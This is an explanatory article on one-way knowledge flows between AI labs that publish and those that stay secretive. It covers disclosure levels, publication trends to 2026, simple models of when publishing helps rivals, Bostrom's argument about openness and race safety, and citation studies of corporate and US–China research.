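# One-way knowledge flows when some AI developers publish and others do not

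## Who publishes, who does not, and what the dispute is about

Some AI developers publish their methods, code or trained models, while others learn from and use that material but release little of their own. When this imbalance lasts, the result is a one-way knowledge flow. Companies, researchers and governments disagree about whether such flows systematically help the more secretive developers.

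The most common example is the Transformer. In 2017, researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which described a neural network design that weighs how strongly each word in a passage bears on the others. A year later OpenAI, then a small research laboratory, used the design to build its first GPT model. OpenAI's post announcing the model, *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018), described the approach as a combination of "two existing ideas", one of them the Transformer. Later GPT models powered ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022 and surprised Google. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, told staff that OpenAI had kept up by reading Google's papers, according to a Washington Post report excerpted by Slashdot (2023). Google then changed its rules so that its researchers could release AI papers only after the company had had a chance to build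 the findings into products, as Fox Business reported in *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*.

The episode is more complicated than the usual account. Google had the Transformer before anyone else, and five years passed between the paper and ChatGPT. OpenAI also added much of its own work on training. In 2023, along with introducing the publication rule, Google sped up its process for turning papers into products. Its managers seem to have thought that slow product development was part of the problem.

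### What a lab can disclose

A publishing lab, in the sense used here, releases enough about its methods, code or weights for outsiders to build on them. A secretive lab withholds its important methods, whatever it sells or announces, so a company with a hugely popular chatbot can still be secretive. Between full openness and silence lie several disclosure levels:

- That a result exists. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts, and in November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Both came from models that the companies had not released, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI“奥本海默”时刻* (2026). Rivals learnt that a model could do such work, which is useful to know, but a proof contains no recipe for the model that found it.
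- The method. The Transformer paper is the standard case: a competent team could read it and write its own version.
- The code. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of GPT linked to a public repository, which spared readers the work of writing the program themselves.
- The weights, meaning the numbers that training has set inside the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model such as Meta's LLaMA. Labs that mostly keep their models closed release some too, among them Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes.
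- The training data. IBM was the only one of thirteen companies to give outsiders enough detail to replicate its training data, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.

A lab can reach a higher level of openness while skipping a lower one. Many release weights but say little about how they produced them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined the download history of 851,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The share of downloads going to models whose makers disclosed available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. In 2025, for the first time, downloads of models with open weights but undisclosed data overtook those of models that met the full definition of open source.

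The distinction matters for the dispute because each level gives a rival different things. Someone who downloads weights gets a working model, can modify it, and can see its architecture. They don't get the data, the training program or the record of failed attempts, which they would want for building a better model.

### One-way flows and ordinary spillovers

A spillover is a benefit from one organisation's research that another gets without paying for it. Every useful publication produces spillovers, and most have nothing to do with secrecy. A flow is one-way when it lasts and little comes back.

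By this test the early history of GPT was an ordinary spillover. OpenAI took the Transformer from Google in 2018, then published its own paper and code, which Google could read and run. The imbalance came later. In 2023 OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever said the company had been "wrong" to share its research so broadly, according to Fox Business. *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that by February 2024 OpenAI was releasing very little about its most advanced work. But it also says Google was sharing little about the inner workings of Gemini, its leading family of models. So the period in which Google published freely and OpenAI did not may have been fairly short, which makes the most famous example of a one-way flow weaker than it first appears.

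Rivals may also discover the same result independently, without the publication. If another team would have arrived at something like the Transformer by 2019, Google gave away a lead of two years at most, but nobody can know whether one would have.

### Publication practice in 2026

Google's restrictions have tightened since 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Some of the seven current and former research scientists the newspaper spoke to said that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before a paper could go out, and that the lab was most reluctant to share work that competitors could exploit or that made Gemini look bad. One current researcher could not imagine the lab releasing the Transformer papers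 for general use now, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), which also links the rules to staff departures.

An embargo only delays disclosure. A six-month delay helps a developer a lot if rivals would have needed two years to find the result themselves, but hardly at all if they were about to find it anyway. The reluctance to publish at all is probably the more important change, but it is harder to measure because outsiders cannot count papers that never appear.

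The broadest industry-wide figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses a list of notable models that the research group Epoch AI curates by hand. Of the 95 models on the list for 2025, 80 came without their training code and 4 had open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal. The most common form of release was access through an API, which lets customers send queries to the developer's servers without receiving the model itself. For several of the models that took the most resources to train, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the developers did not disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or the length of training. The list leaves out most AI development, but it covers the systems that rivals would most like to copy.

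The Foundation Model Transparency Index also suggests that companies are disclosing less. For the index, researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as data, computing power and risk. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall is an artefact, because the researchers changed their criteria in between and added four companies, all of which landed in the bottom half. But there is also evidence that doesn't depend on the scoring, such as Meta issuing no technical report for its flagship Llama 4. Stanford HAI describes DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba as "quite opaque" even though all three release open weights.

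Some labs publish research on some subjects but not others. Anthropic told Albergotti in 2024 that it was committed to publishing all of its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Calling such a lab simply "open" or "closed" would hide this split, which matters to its competitors.

### The claim, for companies and for states

The strongest version of the corporate claim is that publishing puts a lab behind competitors that keep their work secret. Research is expensive mostly because so many attempts fail, and readers of a paper learn which attempt succeeded. A secretive competitor can skip the failures and spend what it saved on improvements that it keeps to itself. It then has everything the publishing lab has released plus its own unpublished work, while the publishing lab has only its own work and whatever others choose to share. If the two are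 otherwise equal, the secretive lab pulls ahead each time the cycle repeats. On this view, what happened with the Transformer was not just the result of one company's slowness, so any lab that keeps publishing while capable competitors do not should expect the same.

The reasoning is similar between states, but the stakes are higher. A company overtaken by a rival that reads its papers loses sales, whereas a government may fear losing a military or intelligence lead that it cannot win back. The government also has fewer remedies, because patents and licences can restrain a competitor subject to the same courts but do little to restrain a foreign defence ministry. Any paper that universities can read for free is also available to weapons laboratories. A state can also order its own institutes not to publish while they continue to read everyone else's work.

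The worry that releasing a model helps competitors is often mixed up with a worry about misuse, though a release could create either problem without the other. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* describes the Biden administration's 2023 request that AI firms secure their model weights, as well as proposals from others to ban the release of weights for sufficiently powerful systems. In both cases, a large part of the concern was that anyone, not just a competitor, could misuse the models.

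The state version also assumes that one country publishes and the other mostly reads, but the public record on the United States and China does not fit that assumption well. China leads in the number of AI publications and in citations, and its share of the hundred most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Chinese companies are also major publishers of open-weight models. The United States produced more notable models in 2025, 50 to China's 30, but American developers have not directly reported how much computing power they used to train their recent models. None of these counts include classified work, where a state-level imbalance would be most serious and least visible.

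### Three replies

One reply is that an organisation needs more than access to papers to use outside research. It needs absorptive capacity, which is the skills, staff and equipment to understand a result and apply it. It may also need tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that papers leave out and that people gain mainly through practice or from each other. University researchers can read every published paper, yet Daniel Zhang of Stanford told Albergotti that doctoral students there often lack the computing power for their theses, and Stanford is well resourced by academic standards. This is a good reply to the idea that publication lets everyone use the research. It is much weaker when the reader is a rich competitor with experienced staff, and OpenAI evidently had enough of what it needed in 2018.

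Another argument is that publishers get something back, because outsiders build on a publication and the original publisher may use their research. *Position* (2025), a paper proposing that frontier labs be obliged to release small versions of their models, uses Meta's LLaMA as an example. It lists about 15,800 citations of the original LLaMA paper and more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies that used models derived from LLaMA. Meta also reported no measurable loss of revenue from its paid services. The paper is advocacy, and citations are only a loose proxy for benefit. It also counts it as a success that several of the safety methods later moved into proprietary models. That is a gain for safety, but it is a bigger problem for the argument, because it means that Meta's secretive competitors benefited too.

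The remaining reply is that secrets leak, so a secretive lab never builds up a large stock of private knowledge. Staff change employers and take what they know with them. Competitors can also train their own models on the outputs of a lab's model, a practice called distillation, which requires access to the model's answers but not publication. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that, according to people at leading labs, talent moves between companies so quickly that the research might as well be public.

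In October 2026 Reuters reported, citing two people who knew of the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what outside safety evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one lab might carry secrets to another, and the ideas under discussion included barring them from working at two labs at once (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all of its work with evaluators, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. Companies that fully believed their secrets were already out would have little reason to bargain over what evaluators publish. A paper also reaches everybody on the same day, while a leak is slower and reaches whoever hires the right person.

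### Relative and absolute advantage

Much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things. Some look at absolute advantage, which is a lab's own rate of progress, and others at relative advantage, which is its position against a rival. Suppose a lab publishes a method, and over the next year outside follow-on research saves it one month of work while the method saves a competitor three. The lab is a month further along than if it had not published, but it has lost two months against the competitor. Even if they agree on these figures, someone who cares about medical discoveries or a growing market will call that a good trade, while someone who thinks the first lab to reach some threshold takes everything will call it a terrible one.

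Labs that withhold information often consider how disclosure would affect their position relative to competitors, and sometimes say so openly. When the independent evaluator METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the company let METR share its highest-level conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's stated aim of removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which did not address whether disclosure would have slowed Anthropic itself.

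Critics of secrecy tend to argue that it slows absolute progress. After the DeepMind embargo became known, Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, warned that researchers across industries would lose access to the lab's work. She doubted that DeepMind would now so readily release a project like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, as The Next Web reported in *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Demis Hassabis, then head of DeepMind, partly agreed in January 2026. He told Albergotti that commercial pressure had made labs less open, which he called a shame but understandable, and that the retreat from open research was one of the things slowing the field. He added that slower progress might be a good thing, because there was still so much to think through.

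## When publishing helps a secretive rival more than the publisher

The model below is a simple arithmetic illustration of when a secretive reader ends up moving faster than the publisher. Its numbers are invented, and it treats "advances" as interchangeable units, which real research results are not.

### Two labs

Suppose a publishing lab makes r_P advances a year through its own work and a secretive lab makes r_S. The secretive lab absorbs a share a of what the publisher releases, so a = 0 means it learns nothing and a = 1 means it can use everything. Publication also brings the publisher follow-on research worth b advances a year. Outsiders usually publish that research as well, so the secretive lab can use a share c of it. Yearly progress is then:

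- publishing lab: r_P + b
- secretive lab: r_S + a·r_P + c·b

Subtracting the shared parts from both totals gives the condition for the secretive lab to progress faster:

r_S > (1 − a)·r_P + (1 − c)·b

The right-hand side is everything the publisher has that its rival can't use. The secretive lab only has to produce more than that, even if its research effort is smaller than the publisher's.

In a hypothetical case, a publisher makes 10 advances a year (r_P = 10) and a secretive lab makes 4 (r_S = 4). Follow-on research is worth 2 advances (b = 2), and the secretive lab can use half of it (c = 0.5).

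| Publisher's choice | Publisher's yearly gain | Secretive lab's yearly gain | Yearly change in publisher's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes, a = 0.5 | 12 | 10 | +2 |
| Publishes, a = 0.7 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Publishes, a = 0.9 | 12 | 14 | −2 |
| Goes silent | 10 | 4 | +6 |

At a = 0.7, a rival that does two fifths as much research as the publisher keeps pace with it. If the publisher stops publishing, its lead grows by 6 advances a year, but its own progress drops from 12 advances a year to 10. After five years without publishing, it has made 50 advances instead of 60, and its rival has made 20 instead of 60.

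A publisher can lose ground by publishing without being overtaken, so it may wrongly conclude that openness is harmless. At a = 0.5 it pulls away from the rival by 2 advances a year, but it would pull away by 6 if it stayed silent. Publishing improves its position relative to the rival only if (1 − c)·b is greater than a·r_P, which with these numbers requires a below 0.1. At a = 0.7, follow-on research would have to be worth more than 14 advances a year, which is more than the lab makes by itself. So in this model, publishing when a capable rival is secretive nearly always reduces the publisher's relative advantage, though it always increases its absolute advantage as long as b is positive. The values of a and b for real labs would have to be measured.

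### What silence and delay buy

The last row of the table assumes that silence works. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) observes that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to something comparable. Commey treats each group's wait for an adequate substitute as random, with every extra route (independent development, theft, distillation, a foreign release) raising the chance of getting one soon. With the paper's illustrative baseline rates, sophisticated adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders 1.43, so restriction delays the defenders longer. Commey is mainly concerned with misuse, but lists well-funded competitors among those who can find substitutes.

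The same reasoning weakens the case for silence between labs. Suppose that 40% of a silent lab's advances reach its rival anyway. The rival then makes 8 advances a year instead of 4, and the silent lab's lead grows by 2 a year instead of 6. At 60%, the lead doesn't grow at all. That is the same result as when the lab published at a = 0.7, but the silent lab also loses the 2 advances a year that follow-on research would have given it. The decision therefore depends on how much more a rival learns from publications than it would have learned without them.

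An embargo is a milder measure, and its effect is easy to overestimate because it sets the rival back only once. If the rival absorbs each advance d years late, then after t years it has absorbed a·r_P·(t − d) advances instead of a·r_P·t. The difference, a·r_P·d, doesn't grow with time. At a = 0.7, a six-month delay leaves the rival 3.5 advances behind where it would otherwise have been, but it then gains 12 a year, the same as without the embargo.

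An embargo like the one DeepMind introduced would also delay the follow-on research. The publisher would lose one advance and the rival half of one, so the publisher would end up 3 advances further ahead than if it had published at once, and would keep that lead. This assumes steady output. If the publisher's output doubles every year, a six-month delay means the rival is reading papers from a time when output was 29% lower, and the number of advances the rival is missing keeps growing.

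### Whether copying runs out

The two-lab model has an implausible feature. At a = 0.9, the secretive lab overtakes a publisher that does two and a half times as much research, then keeps extending its lead by reading the papers of the lab it has already passed.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) treats copying differently in its model of a leading country and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and also closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month by copying. Copying adds less as the gap narrows, so the follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. If both speeds are constant, the gap settles at the leader's speed minus the follower's own research speed, divided by the share of the gap that copying closes each month.

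If the leader's own research produces 10 advances a year and the follower's produces 4, with no follow-on research, and 10.6% of the gap closes each month (Gan's illustrative figure), the gap settles at about 4.7 advances, or between five and six months of the leader's work. From then on, the follower advances as fast as the leader but stays that far behind indefinitely.

Which version is closer to reality depends on how much the labs' discoveries differ. If all labs make the same discoveries in the same order, a lab level with the publisher has nothing to learn from its papers. If they explore different things, even a lab that is ahead overall can learn from a paper on something it never tried. Real labs are probably somewhere in between, so a fixed value of a overstates the danger that the rival will overtake the publisher, and the error grows as the rival gets closer.

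Fading also makes a lead over a copier last longer than the lag suggests. In Gan's calibration, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's knowledge. If the leader stopped advancing, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would rely increasingly on its own slower research. Gan inferred the 81% rather than measuring it, using assumptions about the lag and the catch-up time from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The model includes growing computing power and the risk of catastrophe, which the two-lab arithmetic omits. But it treats all diffusion alike, whether through papers, staff or theft, so a leader can't use it to estimate how much it would gain if it stopped publishing.

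### Many open labs and one secretive lab

Now suppose there are n open labs and one secretive lab, each making r advances a year, and leave follow-on research out. Each open lab absorbs a share a of the work of the other n − 1 open labs. The secretive lab absorbs the same share from all n. Their totals are:

- each open lab: r + (n − 1)·a·r
- secretive lab: r + n·a·r

The difference is always a·r, because the secretive lab has one more lab to learn from than each open lab does. As n grows, everyone's total grows and the same difference becomes proportionally smaller. With r = 10 and a = 0.7:

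| Open labs | Each open lab's yearly gain | Secretive lab's yearly gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 17 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 38 | 45 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 73 | 80 | 1.10 |

How reassuring this is depends on what the labs are competing for. Customers choosing between products might barely notice a 10% difference. But in a race to some threshold, 7 extra advances a year still add up to a lead of 35 after five years, however many open labs there are.

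Openness is also fragile here. If the secretive lab in the ten-lab case began to publish, it would lose its lead and gain nothing, because it would still make 80 advances a year while each of the others would rise from 73 to 80. An open lab that stopped publishing would still make 73, but the remaining open labs would fall to 66. If every lab reasoned this way, all eleven would make 10 advances a year each instead of 80.

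Economists have found the same conflict in formal models of two competing firms. *A note on endogenous spillovers in a non-tournament R&D duopoly* (Poyago-Theotoky, 1999) shows that firms disclose none of their research when they choose it separately and share all of it when they cooperate. A lab gets follow-on research only by publishing, which could change its decision, but in the ten-lab case that benefit would have to outweigh the 7 advances that each rival gains.

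This arithmetic also takes each lab's research effort as given. In *One-Way Spillovers, Endogenous Innovator/Imitator Roles and Research Joint Ventures*, Amir and Wooders model two identical firms that choose how much research to do when knowledge can flow only one way between them. The firms always choose different amounts, and end up as an innovator and an imitator of different sizes. So the one-way flow may partly cause a gap between r_P and r_S. If a secretive lab responds to free knowledge by cutting its own research, r_S falls and overtaking becomes less likely.

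### When a lab would choose to open

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) treats openness as a move in a game between AI developers, which may be companies or countries. Each developer has a starting position. Opening its model adds a fixed community gain to its own position and a fixed amount to each rival's, which may differ between rivals. The paper describes the race as winner-takes-all, and each developer tries to maximise its own position minus that of its best competitor.

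A lab in this game opens only if its community gain at least equals the resulting rise in the best competitor's position. In the two-lab example, the community gain is b = 2, and at a = 0.7 the rival gains a·r_P + c·b = 8, so the publisher would close. It would open only if a were 0.1 or lower, the same threshold as before.

When the game has more than two labs, a publisher can choose to open even if a secretive lab gains more from it than the publisher does. Suppose a publisher stands at 100, a strong competitor at 98 and a secretive lab at 60, and opening would add 2, 1 and 8 respectively. The publisher's margin over its best competitor rises from 2 to 3, so it opens. The secretive lab's larger gain doesn't affect this choice because that lab is still too far behind to be the best competitor.

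Mladenovic and colleagues also conclude that trailing labs have more reason to be open than leaders do, because leaders learn little from them and the trailing labs still get the community's help. In that case the secretive readers are mostly the leaders, whereas the usual worry is about a secretive pursuer learning from an open leader.

The labs choose only once, though, which matters a lot when the flow of knowledge is lasting. If the publisher faced the same choice every year, with the same gains and equal internal progress at all three labs, it would publish for five years. It would stop in the sixth, because publishing again would make the secretive lab its nearest competitor. Each of the five decisions to publish would be right by the rules of the game, but together they would cut the publisher's lead over the secretive lab from 40 to 10.

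The game does not model computing power or safety. Its payoff is only loosely winner-takes-all. Cutting a deficit from 40 to 39 counts as much as extending a lead from 2 to 3, though cutting that deficit might be worth almost nothing in a race with a single prize. This makes the result about trailing labs less certain. The paper also allows partial openness, such as releasing only weights, and proves that a stable set of choices always exists in that case.

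For total progress the answer is simpler. As long as all the gains are positive, opening adds to every position and subtracts from none, so the sum is highest when everyone opens. (A corollary in the paper equates every stable outcome with the highest total, but that doesn't follow from its own definitions: two labs can both rationally stay closed when opening would have raised the sum.)

A rival may also change its own research effort in response to what it reads. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes a lab that has found a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish a warning. The warning contains no technical instructions, so it gives rivals effectively no direct technical help. But it suggests that the lab is ahead, which may lead a competitor to speed up its research. Labs with the most valuable leads lose the most from this, so they stay silent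 more often.

Ding also points to OpenAI's report that it launched a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. In the two-lab example, if publication spurs the secretive lab to make 5 advances a year instead of 4, it needs only a = 0.6, rather than 0.7, to keep pace. But if the lead looks too large, the rival could give up instead.

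### Bostrom and the cost of a close race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether openness is good for the world, and explicitly set aside what individual labs gain or lose from it. He used "openness" mostly to mean releasing source code, algorithms and ideas as soon as practicable. He argued mainly in words rather than mathematics, and covered computing power, safety and the possibility that one developer comes to dominate.

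Bostrom thought it plausible that a single developer's decision to be more open speeds up the field's absolute progress, especially in basic research. But he mentions a model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which, under some conditions, philanthropic research crowds out so much private research that growth slows. He also notes that copying takes time and effort, so whoever has an idea first may enjoy a brief monopoly even after publishing it. This is the head start from the delay calculation, which can be profitable even though it doesn't grow.

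The central claim is that openness makes the race closer. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can work near the frontier.

A footnote in the paper gives a toy model of why. Suppose an AI system requires several key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding any one of them in the time available. Ten researchers working together have a 63% chance. If one idea is needed, the group is 6.6 times as likely to succeed. If five are needed and nobody shares anything, it is about 13,000 times as likely, because its advantage multiplies with every idea. Publish four of the five and the ratio falls back to 6.6. (The formula is Bostrom's, but the 9.5% is chosen for illustration.)

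A one-way flow breaks the assumption that algorithms become equal. The secretive lab has both the public algorithms and its private ones, so a publisher would need an advantage in computing power or data to stay level. The two-lab model leaves out both computing power and data, which can raise or lower what a rival gains from a paper. A lab with few chips may understand a paper fully but be unable to use it, while a lab with far more chips than the publisher could gain more from the method than the publisher did, which would be like having *a* above 1.

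Bostrom thinks a close race is dangerous mainly because the leader loses the chance to be careful. If making an otherwise finished system safe takes another six months, a leader with a smaller margin may have to choose between doing that work and staying ahead. The same applies if the safe version runs much more slowly. In the two-lab example, the publisher adds 6 advances to its lead by not publishing for a year. If nothing leaks, the rival needs a year and a half to make those up, so the publisher could pause development for that long and keep its original lead. Publishing at a = 0.7 would have gained it no such time.

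Other models make the link to safety explicit. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that skimp on precautions to finish first. Disaster can become more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other, or when they know how capable the others are. A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, finds that this knowledge can lower the risk when rivals learn they are far apart, because they compete less, but raise it when they learn they are close, because they cut corners. Both papers concern information about capabilities, so announcing a result could change the risk even if nobody could copy the method.

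Bostrom made an exception for timing. If the critical stage is far off, whatever a lab publishes now would probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness might reduce the lab's lead at that stage only slightly. In the two-lab model, an advance published in the first year disadvantages the publisher forever, so the model probably overstates the long-run harm to the publisher. A lab could stay open at first and close later. But Bostrom points out that rivals would then have no reason to treat its openness as a commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI, and that commitment was one of the main reasons for wanting openness.

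## What citations show about who uses whose research

How much a rival gains from a publication depends on how much of it the rival can absorb, which was the value *a* in the two-lab model. Nobody observes *a* directly. Researchers who want to know who uses whose work mostly count citations, because papers and patents list earlier work and databases hold more than a billion of these links. A citation shows that someone thought the work was relevant, but not how much it helped. Citations can therefore indicate which way knowledge flows and roughly how strongly, but they can't supply a value for *a*.

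### How a citation becomes evidence

Citations between papers trace how researchers use earlier research. Citations from patents to papers are more useful for studying competition, because a patent usually covers an invention that a company thought worth protecting. Both kinds are noisy, because authors sometimes cite work out of courtesy, and patent attorneys and examiners add references the inventor may never have read.

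Raw counts also favour whoever publishes most. Suppose country A has 900 patents, country B has 100, and everyone cites at random. B's inventors will send 90% of their citations to A, while A's inventors will send 10% to B. B looks dependent on A although nobody prefers anyone's work. The usual correction divides citations by the number of patents available to cite. In the version that Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, use, a country's reliance on foreign work is:

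(citations to foreign patents ÷ foreign patents available) ÷ (citations to domestic patents ÷ domestic patents available)

For B this is (90 ÷ 900) ÷ (10 ÷ 100) = 1, which means no preference. A value of 0.5 would mean B's inventors are half as likely to cite a given foreign patent as a given domestic one.

### Rivals' citations and corporate publishing

*Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) provides the most direct evidence on companies. It links about 800,000 corporate papers from 1980 to 2015 to the patents that cited them, and finds that companies produce more research when their own inventions use it and less when rivals' inventions do. An earlier version (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) sets out the data and estimates at length.

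The sample is 3,807 publicly traded American manufacturing companies with at least one patent and some R&D spending. About 140,000 of their patents cited about 70,000 of the papers, fewer than one in ten. To check whether the citations reflected use of the research, Arora and colleagues compared them with a 1994 survey of industrial lab directors. Companies whose patents cited more corporate papers also tended to report that other firms' research had been important to a recent major project.

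A citation from another company isn't necessarily a loss for the company that did the research. A chip maker, for example, loses no customers when a drug company's patent cites its paper. Arora and colleagues therefore weighted each outside citation by how much the two companies' sales overlapped across industries, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among companies with at least one cited paper, each company's research received an average of 8.6 citations a year from other companies' patents, or 3.1 after the weighting, and 3.9 from its own patents. Many of the outside citations came from companies that were not close competitors.

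Papers that were useful to the company that published them were mostly useful to others too. Papers that a company's own patents cited received 1.1 outside citations on average, compared with 0.1 for the rest. A company therefore can't easily publish the research that matters most to it without others using it.

The main estimate compares each company with itself over time, controlling for its R&D, its patents and changes that affected all companies in a given year. A doubling of citations from rivals' patents is associated with about 5% fewer papers from the company two years later (an elasticity of −0.076). The figure is about 10% (−0.146) in a version that uses tax credits to get closer to cause and effect. At the sample average, 0.64 of a citation from the company's own patents offsets one from a rival's. These effects are modest, and a company that makes good use of its own research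 can apparently tolerate a lot of use by rivals. Investors also value a company's research more if the company uses it and less if rivals do.

Rivals' papers and rivals' patents also have opposite associations with a company's value. It is higher when close competitors have published more and lower when they have patented more. This fits the worry about one-way flows fairly well, since a competitor that publishes gives something back. (It is not a clean comparison of open and secretive rivals, because a patent also discloses an invention.)

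Over the period, the rate at which patents cited the available corporate papers rose by about 350% for rivals' patents and about 150% for the companies' own. Companies also published about 60% fewer papers per dollar of sales. Arora and colleagues calculated in 2020 that the changes in use could account for up to 40% of the fall in publishing.

That figure is probably too high. The calculation multiplies the elasticity by the percentage rise (0.146 × 350% is about 51%), which works for small changes but not for a rise to four and a half times the original level. If the effect compounds instead, the increase in rivals' use cuts publishing by about 20%. Companies' greater use of their own research offsets some of that, leaving a fall of about 13%. Publishing relative to sales fell by 60%, so the changes in use would explain closer to a fifth of the decline. In the 2021 abstract, Arora and colleagues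 say only that companies are likely to shift away from research as they become more sensitive to rivals using it.

### Whether use by rivals causes companies to publish less

In the 2020 version, Arora and colleagues write that they "do not claim our estimates of these relationships as causal". One difficulty is that when a field looks promising, a company publishes more in it and its rivals cite the company more. This can hide any discouraging effect of rivals' citations on the company's publishing.

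Tax credits partly solve the problem. When state or federal credits make R&D cheaper for rivals, the rivals patent more and so cite more, whether or not the company's field has become more promising. Using only the variation that comes from these credits roughly doubles the estimated effect, as one would expect if booming fields had masked part of it.

But a tax credit can also help a rival hire more engineers and improve its products without reading anyone's papers, and a company may cut its research simply because it faces a stronger competitor. The tax-credit method can't separate this effect from the harm that comes from rivals using the company's research. In regressions without the tax credits, the estimate stays at almost −0.09 after controlling for rivals' R&D, papers or patents. That is somewhat reassuring, though these regressions bring back the problem of booming fields.

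The association is close to zero after one year and strongest after four or five, which would make sense if managers wind down research programmes slowly.

A bigger problem for AI is that the study measures research by published papers, so its data can't distinguish a company that closes its laboratory from one that keeps the laboratory but stops publishing. Google's 2023 restrictions were of the second kind, as is the choice to stop publishing in the two-lab model. The study is decent evidence that companies respond when rivals use their work, but it doesn't show whether they do less research or hide more of it. It also doesn't measure whether the rivals overtake them. The sample ends in 2015 and excludes privately held companies, which OpenAI and Anthropic were while AI labs became more secretive.

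### American and Chinese research

Fang and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence on countries. They trained a language model to recognise AI patents among 7.7 million American and 5.4 million Chinese patents, then applied the size correction described above. Chinese AI inventors relied more on American patents than American AI inventors did on Chinese ones. Cross-border citations became more common in both directions, so the two countries' AI research does not seem to have been separating, at least up to 2023.

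The size correction treats every patent as equally worth citing, which is questionable. China granted 183,302 AI patents in 2023 and the United States 48,197. If many of the Chinese patents are weak, American inventors will appear to neglect Chinese work and Chinese inventors to prefer American work, even if both cite whatever is useful.

Fang and colleagues also compare AI with other fields within each country. Chinese AI patents cite American patents more than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents cite Chinese patents less than other American patents do. AI and non-AI inventors have the same number of patents available to cite, so that number doesn't affect this comparison.

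This comparison is also flawed because AI patents averaged 16.2% of American patents and 9.4% of Chinese ones between 2010 and 2023. AI patents probably cite mostly other AI patents, so even an inventor with no preference for either country would have found relatively more to cite among American patents. Chinese inventors probably did draw more on American AI work, but the difference in what was available to cite may explain some of the gap.

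*Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 39.35 million papers from all fields, published between 2000 and 2022. Its statistical model accounts for the distance between cities and for some cities being cited more overall. Researchers in China and the United States strongly preferred to cite work from their own country. Chinese papers were also far more likely to cite American research than the reverse, and American papers showed almost no tendency to cite Chinese research.

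An older study, *One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022), shows a similar imbalance within AI. It examined papers from 2012 to 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Chinese papers were 34% of the sample but received only 9% of the citations in American papers. American papers were 60% of the sample and received 34% of the citations in Chinese papers.

Zhao and colleagues describe this as two communities neglecting each other, but their percentages also show a large asymmetry. Only 21% of the citations in Chinese papers were to Chinese work, whereas 41% of those in American papers were to American work. With these figures, the formula for patents gives a reliance on the other country of about 0.92 for China and 0.39 for the United States. By this rough measure, Chinese researchers were almost as likely to cite a given American paper as a given Chinese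 one.

The study has serious gaps. Zhao and colleagues kept only 1,792 of 9,460 papers, dropping those with missing affiliations, authors in more than one region, or authors from large multinational companies. The sample therefore leaves out Google, Microsoft and Tencent, whose research matters a great deal to the dispute. The cited work also includes older papers from outside the conference, which are less likely to be Chinese, so 0.92 may overstate how willing Chinese researchers were to cite foreign work.

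### Dependence, home bias, language or neglect

The simplest explanation for the imbalance is that Chinese AI depended on American research. Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, compared the topics of AI papers in the two countries and found that China's lag behind the United States had disappeared by 2018. They credit open access to papers and algorithms, along with Chinese researchers abroad and those who returned home. Someone worried about one-way flows would predict this result, but it doesn't show how much of the catching up was due to American papers, because researchers can arrive at the same topics for many reasons.

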